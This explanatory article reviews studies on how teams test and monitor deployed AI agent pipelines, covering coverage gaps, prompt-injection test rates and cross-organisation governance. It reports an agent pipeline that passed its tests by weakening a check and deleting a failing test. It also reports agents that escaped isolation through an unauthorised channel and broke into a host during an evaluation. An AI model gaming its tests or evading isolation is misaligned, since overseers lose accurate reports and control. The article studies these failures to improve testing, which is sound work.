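Many teams rely on a person to catch wrong outputs. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use.

### How teams check deployed agents

Sixteen of the interviewed teams had defined the order of tasks in advance, which was the usual design. One system, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Runs also tend to be short. In the survey, 68 percent of 60 systems took about ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

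Only 31 people answered the survey question about evaluation methods. About 23 of them (74 percent) used human review, 16 used a model as a judge and 13 used rules. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74 percent depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many used it. Even if the sample were random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 86 percent, and this sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks.

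Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Some had little choice because regulated fields offer few public examples, and collecting and labelling private ones can take months. The team behind the insurance system may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

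Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In some systems, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose the judge passes 900 reports and an expert checks 45 of them and finds no errors. By the clean-run formula, about 6 percent of the passed reports, or more than 50, could still be wrong. The expert also needs the source, which the reviewer agent in the financial pipeline lacked.

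Many teams limit the damage an agent can do. One team's agents investigate technical incidents and write bug reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Another team keeps old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break a working sequence. These precautions limit the harm from failures, but teams still have to measure how often failures happen. The interviews leave out most projects that never reached users, so they can't show which habits helped teams get a system working.

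### What open-source projects test

Published code shows which parts of a system developers test automatically. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks and 110,891 from 439 applications built with such frameworks. They read a sample of 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

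| Part of the system | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers and similar resources | 30% | 39% |
| The language model | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

One percent of either sample is about four test functions, so the exact share for prompts is uncertain but clearly small. Tests of several agents working together were also rare. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers focus on the parts they can reliably control and check. A model's output is harder to check than a parser's because a given input may have many right answers instead of one.

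Between a fifth and a quarter of the tests replaced some part of the system with a stand-in. If the stand-in is a prepared model reply, the test checks how the surrounding code handles that reply, so it would still pass if the provider changed the model or a developer deleted half the prompt.

Almost no tests used methods designed for variable output. DeepEval, which uses a model to judge output against written criteria, appeared in 1.1 percent of the application tests and none of the framework tests. In one example, the judge checks that an agent's reply names the right company and no other. An ordinary text search could check for the right name at no cost.

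Ten applications contained about 70 percent of all the application tests, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each application in proportion to its number of tests, so about 267 of the 382 sampled functions came from those ten. The other 115 were too few to include one from each of the remaining 429 applications. The percentages therefore describe the pool of tests rather than a typical application. The study also counted only Python unit tests with conventional names, which leaves out separate evaluation scripts and human review.

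Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for a wider range of evidence in 157 popular open-source agent projects:

| What the project contains | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial exercises | 78 (50%) |
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 (5%) |

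In 45 of the projects, Dai and colleagues found a route by which outside text, such as a web page or a tool's reply, might influence a later command or disclosure. Eight projects had prompt-injection tests, so at least 37 of the 45 had such a route and no test for it. The researchers treat these routes as places to review, not as confirmed weaknesses.

They recorded only whether tests existed, not how good they were. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, tests that its program puts a fixed header before other text in a prompt and rejects malformed file paths. These tests are useful for checking the code that assembles the prompt, but they would not show whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in a correctly named file.

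### Testing the code that acts on a model's reply

Projects with many tests can still leave much of the code between agents untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten widely used systems, five of which have several agents. They examined ordinary code whose behaviour depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a reply and starts the requested tool.

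On average, the projects' own tests ran 44 percent of these lines. They detected only 34 percent of the small faults the researchers inserted. Most of the undetected faults were in code the tests never ran, but the tests ran many of the others and still passed.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decision points, where the code chooses between alternatives. Tests had tried every alternative at about a quarter of these points and missed half entirely. Orchestration, the code that directs the agents' work, had the weakest coverage. Tests had fully covered 14 of its 98 sampled decision points and never reached 62, whereas they had fully covered 63 of 165 for tool calls. Tool calls have fixed fields that a tester can easily fill in, while orchestration often depends on what happened earlier in the run.

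Line coverage didn't clearly depend on whether a system had several agents. It averaged 39 percent in the five multi-agent systems and 49 percent in the five single-agent ones, but without one project, Kimi Code, the single-agent average would also be about 39 percent.

Kimi Code's tests ran 93 percent of the lines that depend on model output. Its developers had built a reusable fake model, prepared replies with all the required fields, and scripts that reproduce valid sequences of messages, so a tester can change one detail of a reply without rebuilding everything around it. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many prepared replies, but its developers organised them less systematically, and its tests ran 57 percent of such lines. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the difference to these reusable parts. This is plausible, but it rests on a close look at only two projects.

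To see whether the gaps mattered, the researchers built a test generator that works out what each part of the code requires from the others. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the systems. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. The generator's tests also detected 43 of 250 older bugs, compared with two for the best existing generator. This is stronger evidence than most coverage studies offer, because the new tests found real bugs. However, the results don't separate the effect of reaching more code from that of using more realistic inputs, and the generator still missed most of the older bugs.

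### A pipeline that repaired its own tests

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) reports on a pipeline of five agents that tested a large business web application. An explorer agent chose features to test by reading documentation and examining pages. A planner wrote a scenario for each feature, a coder turned it into a test program, and an executor ran the program. If the test failed, a correction agent rewrote it and sent it back to the executor.

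Uncertainty built up along this chain. If the explorer misunderstood a page and listed a feature that didn't exist, the planner would write a sensible scenario for it, the coder would write a program to match, and the correction agent would try to repair a test that could never work. The coder also added its own errors. It wrote programs without checking the live page and sometimes referred to buttons or commands that weren't there. Lee analysed 300 reports covering 126 days and found such inventions in 36 of them.

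Lee sorted the reports into ten groups by the kind of test involved:

| What happened | Groups |
|---|---|
| All tests passed at the first attempt | 1 |
| The correction agent repaired the tests | 4 |
| The tests passed after the agent weakened a check | 1 |
| The tests passed after the agent deleted one | 1 |
| The tests never passed, with no repair attempt recorded | 2 |
| The pipeline never produced a runnable test | 1 |

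Seven of the ten groups ended with all their tests passing. In one of these groups, however, a test that had required a value of exactly 5 ended up accepting almost any value. In another, the agent deleted a test it couldn't fix, and the final report showed a 100 percent pass rate for the remaining tests. Excluding these two groups gives Lee's stricter figure of 50 percent. Both are silent failures of the testing system, because a developer reading the final report would see only success.

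The paper gives the average number of repair attempts as 4.4 in the abstract and 3.4 in the results. The counts for the seven groups add up to 24 repair attempts, so the correct average is 3.4. The average is 4.4 if each group's first run is also counted.

In the largest failure, which accounted for 113 of the 300 reports, the planner wrote a plausible scenario but the coder's reply contained no code that the program could extract. The 113 reports were consecutive, so they are better understood as one long breakdown than as evidence that the coder fails 38 percent of the time. The program reported that it had found no code, but nothing stopped it from starting again.

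Lee had already placed some restrictions on the pipeline. It had a limit on retries, which reached 16 in the worst case, and a list of features to skip when a login or network problem blocked them. Neither prevented the breakdown, because the retry limit applied within a cycle and the pipeline then began another. After seeing the results, Lee recommended further restrictions:

- A gate at each handoff should confirm that the message contains what the next agent needs. A simple rule could have detected the missing code.
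- A person should approve any change that weakens a check or reduces the number of tests.
- After six or seven failed repairs, the pipeline should pass the problem to a person.

Six would have been enough for every sound repair in these records, since the only group that needed seven passed because of the deleted test. Lee does not report running the pipeline with all these rules in place, so their effect is unknown. The records also come from one application, and Lee alone classified the failures. The records are good reason to compare the old and new versions of any test an agent repairs, but they can't be used to estimate how often other systems would weaken their tests.

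### Agents that communicate outside the planned sequence

Agents that can message one another freely can fail in ways that a fixed sequence prevents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which interactions between agents made small errors worse. One exchange ran for at least nine days.

The exercise involved interacting agents, not a pipeline with a set order. A pipeline runs a similar risk only if its agents can send work back without limit. A tester can check for this by giving the writer a request that the researcher can't satisfy and confirming that the program eventually stops.

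Agents may also communicate through channels the developer never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

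Tests of declared connections, such as the allowed tools and routes that Kahani and Bagherzadeh listed, would miss such a channel even at full coverage. Testers have to look for unlisted connections separately, by recording the files and network addresses each agent uses and comparing them with the design.

A much more ordinary version could occur in the financial pipeline if the researcher and the analyst can both write to the same temporary folder. The researcher might leave notes there from one company's filing, and the analyst might find them while working on the next company's filing. The analyst would then have received two messages from the researcher, although the design includes only one handoff between them.

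One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but reports like these can't show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the comparable runs that didn't fail. Three reported failures could mean a rate of one in ten if there were 30 runs, or one in a million if there were three million. People are also far more likely to write about a strange incident than an uneventful run. A team can use incident reports to add test cases, but it needs its own runs to estimate a failure rate.

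### Pipelines that cross organisations

Most of the methods described so far assume that one team controls every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three arrangements by how much common governance the agents share. The financial pipeline could fit any of them:

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Example |
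|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | A firm runs all four agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | A data supplier runs the researcher under a contract |
| Open environment | No central authority | The notes come from an unknown party's agent on the internet |

With each step down the table, the firm loses what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach", the ability to control the whole system on its own. They reserve the word "agent" for systems that plan, act and observe the results in a loop. A writer that makes a single model call would fall outside that definition, but the loss of control is the same whether or not the writer counts as an agent.

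When the supplier's researcher agent hands its notes to the firm's analyst agent, the firm sees only those notes unless the contract provides for more. If they give revenue of $421 million instead of $412 million, the firm can't tell whether the researcher misread the filing or downloaded the wrong one. It also can't correct the researcher's input and replay the run, so it can't find which of the supplier's steps caused the error.

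The firm can still test everything on its own side. It can store the notes it receives, use them for component tests, damage copies of them to see how the analyst reacts, and place a gate before the analyst. Because company filings are public, the gate can check important figures against them. This check may be more useful than access to the supplier's trace, which would show how an error arose but might not show that the figure was wrong.

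A change at the supplier is harder to handle because the firm may not know about it. In the earlier example, a new researcher model raised the share of notes in thousands of dollars from 5 to 40 percent, and the analyst failed more often. The firm could count the notes in thousands in each batch of 20 and raise an alarm if there were four or more. Assuming the notes vary independently, this rule would give a false alarm on 1.6 percent of batches before the change and miss the change in 1.6 percent of batches after it. But it would detect only changes in units, so the firm would need similar checks for length, missing fields and anything else that affects its analyst.

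Under federated governance, the two organisations can agree on more. The supplier might announce new versions in advance, attach an identifier to each message so both sides can find the matching records, and run an agreed set of filings before every change. In an open environment, the firm may have nobody to make such an agreement with, so it has to treat every incoming message as untrusted text and limit what its own agents can do with it.
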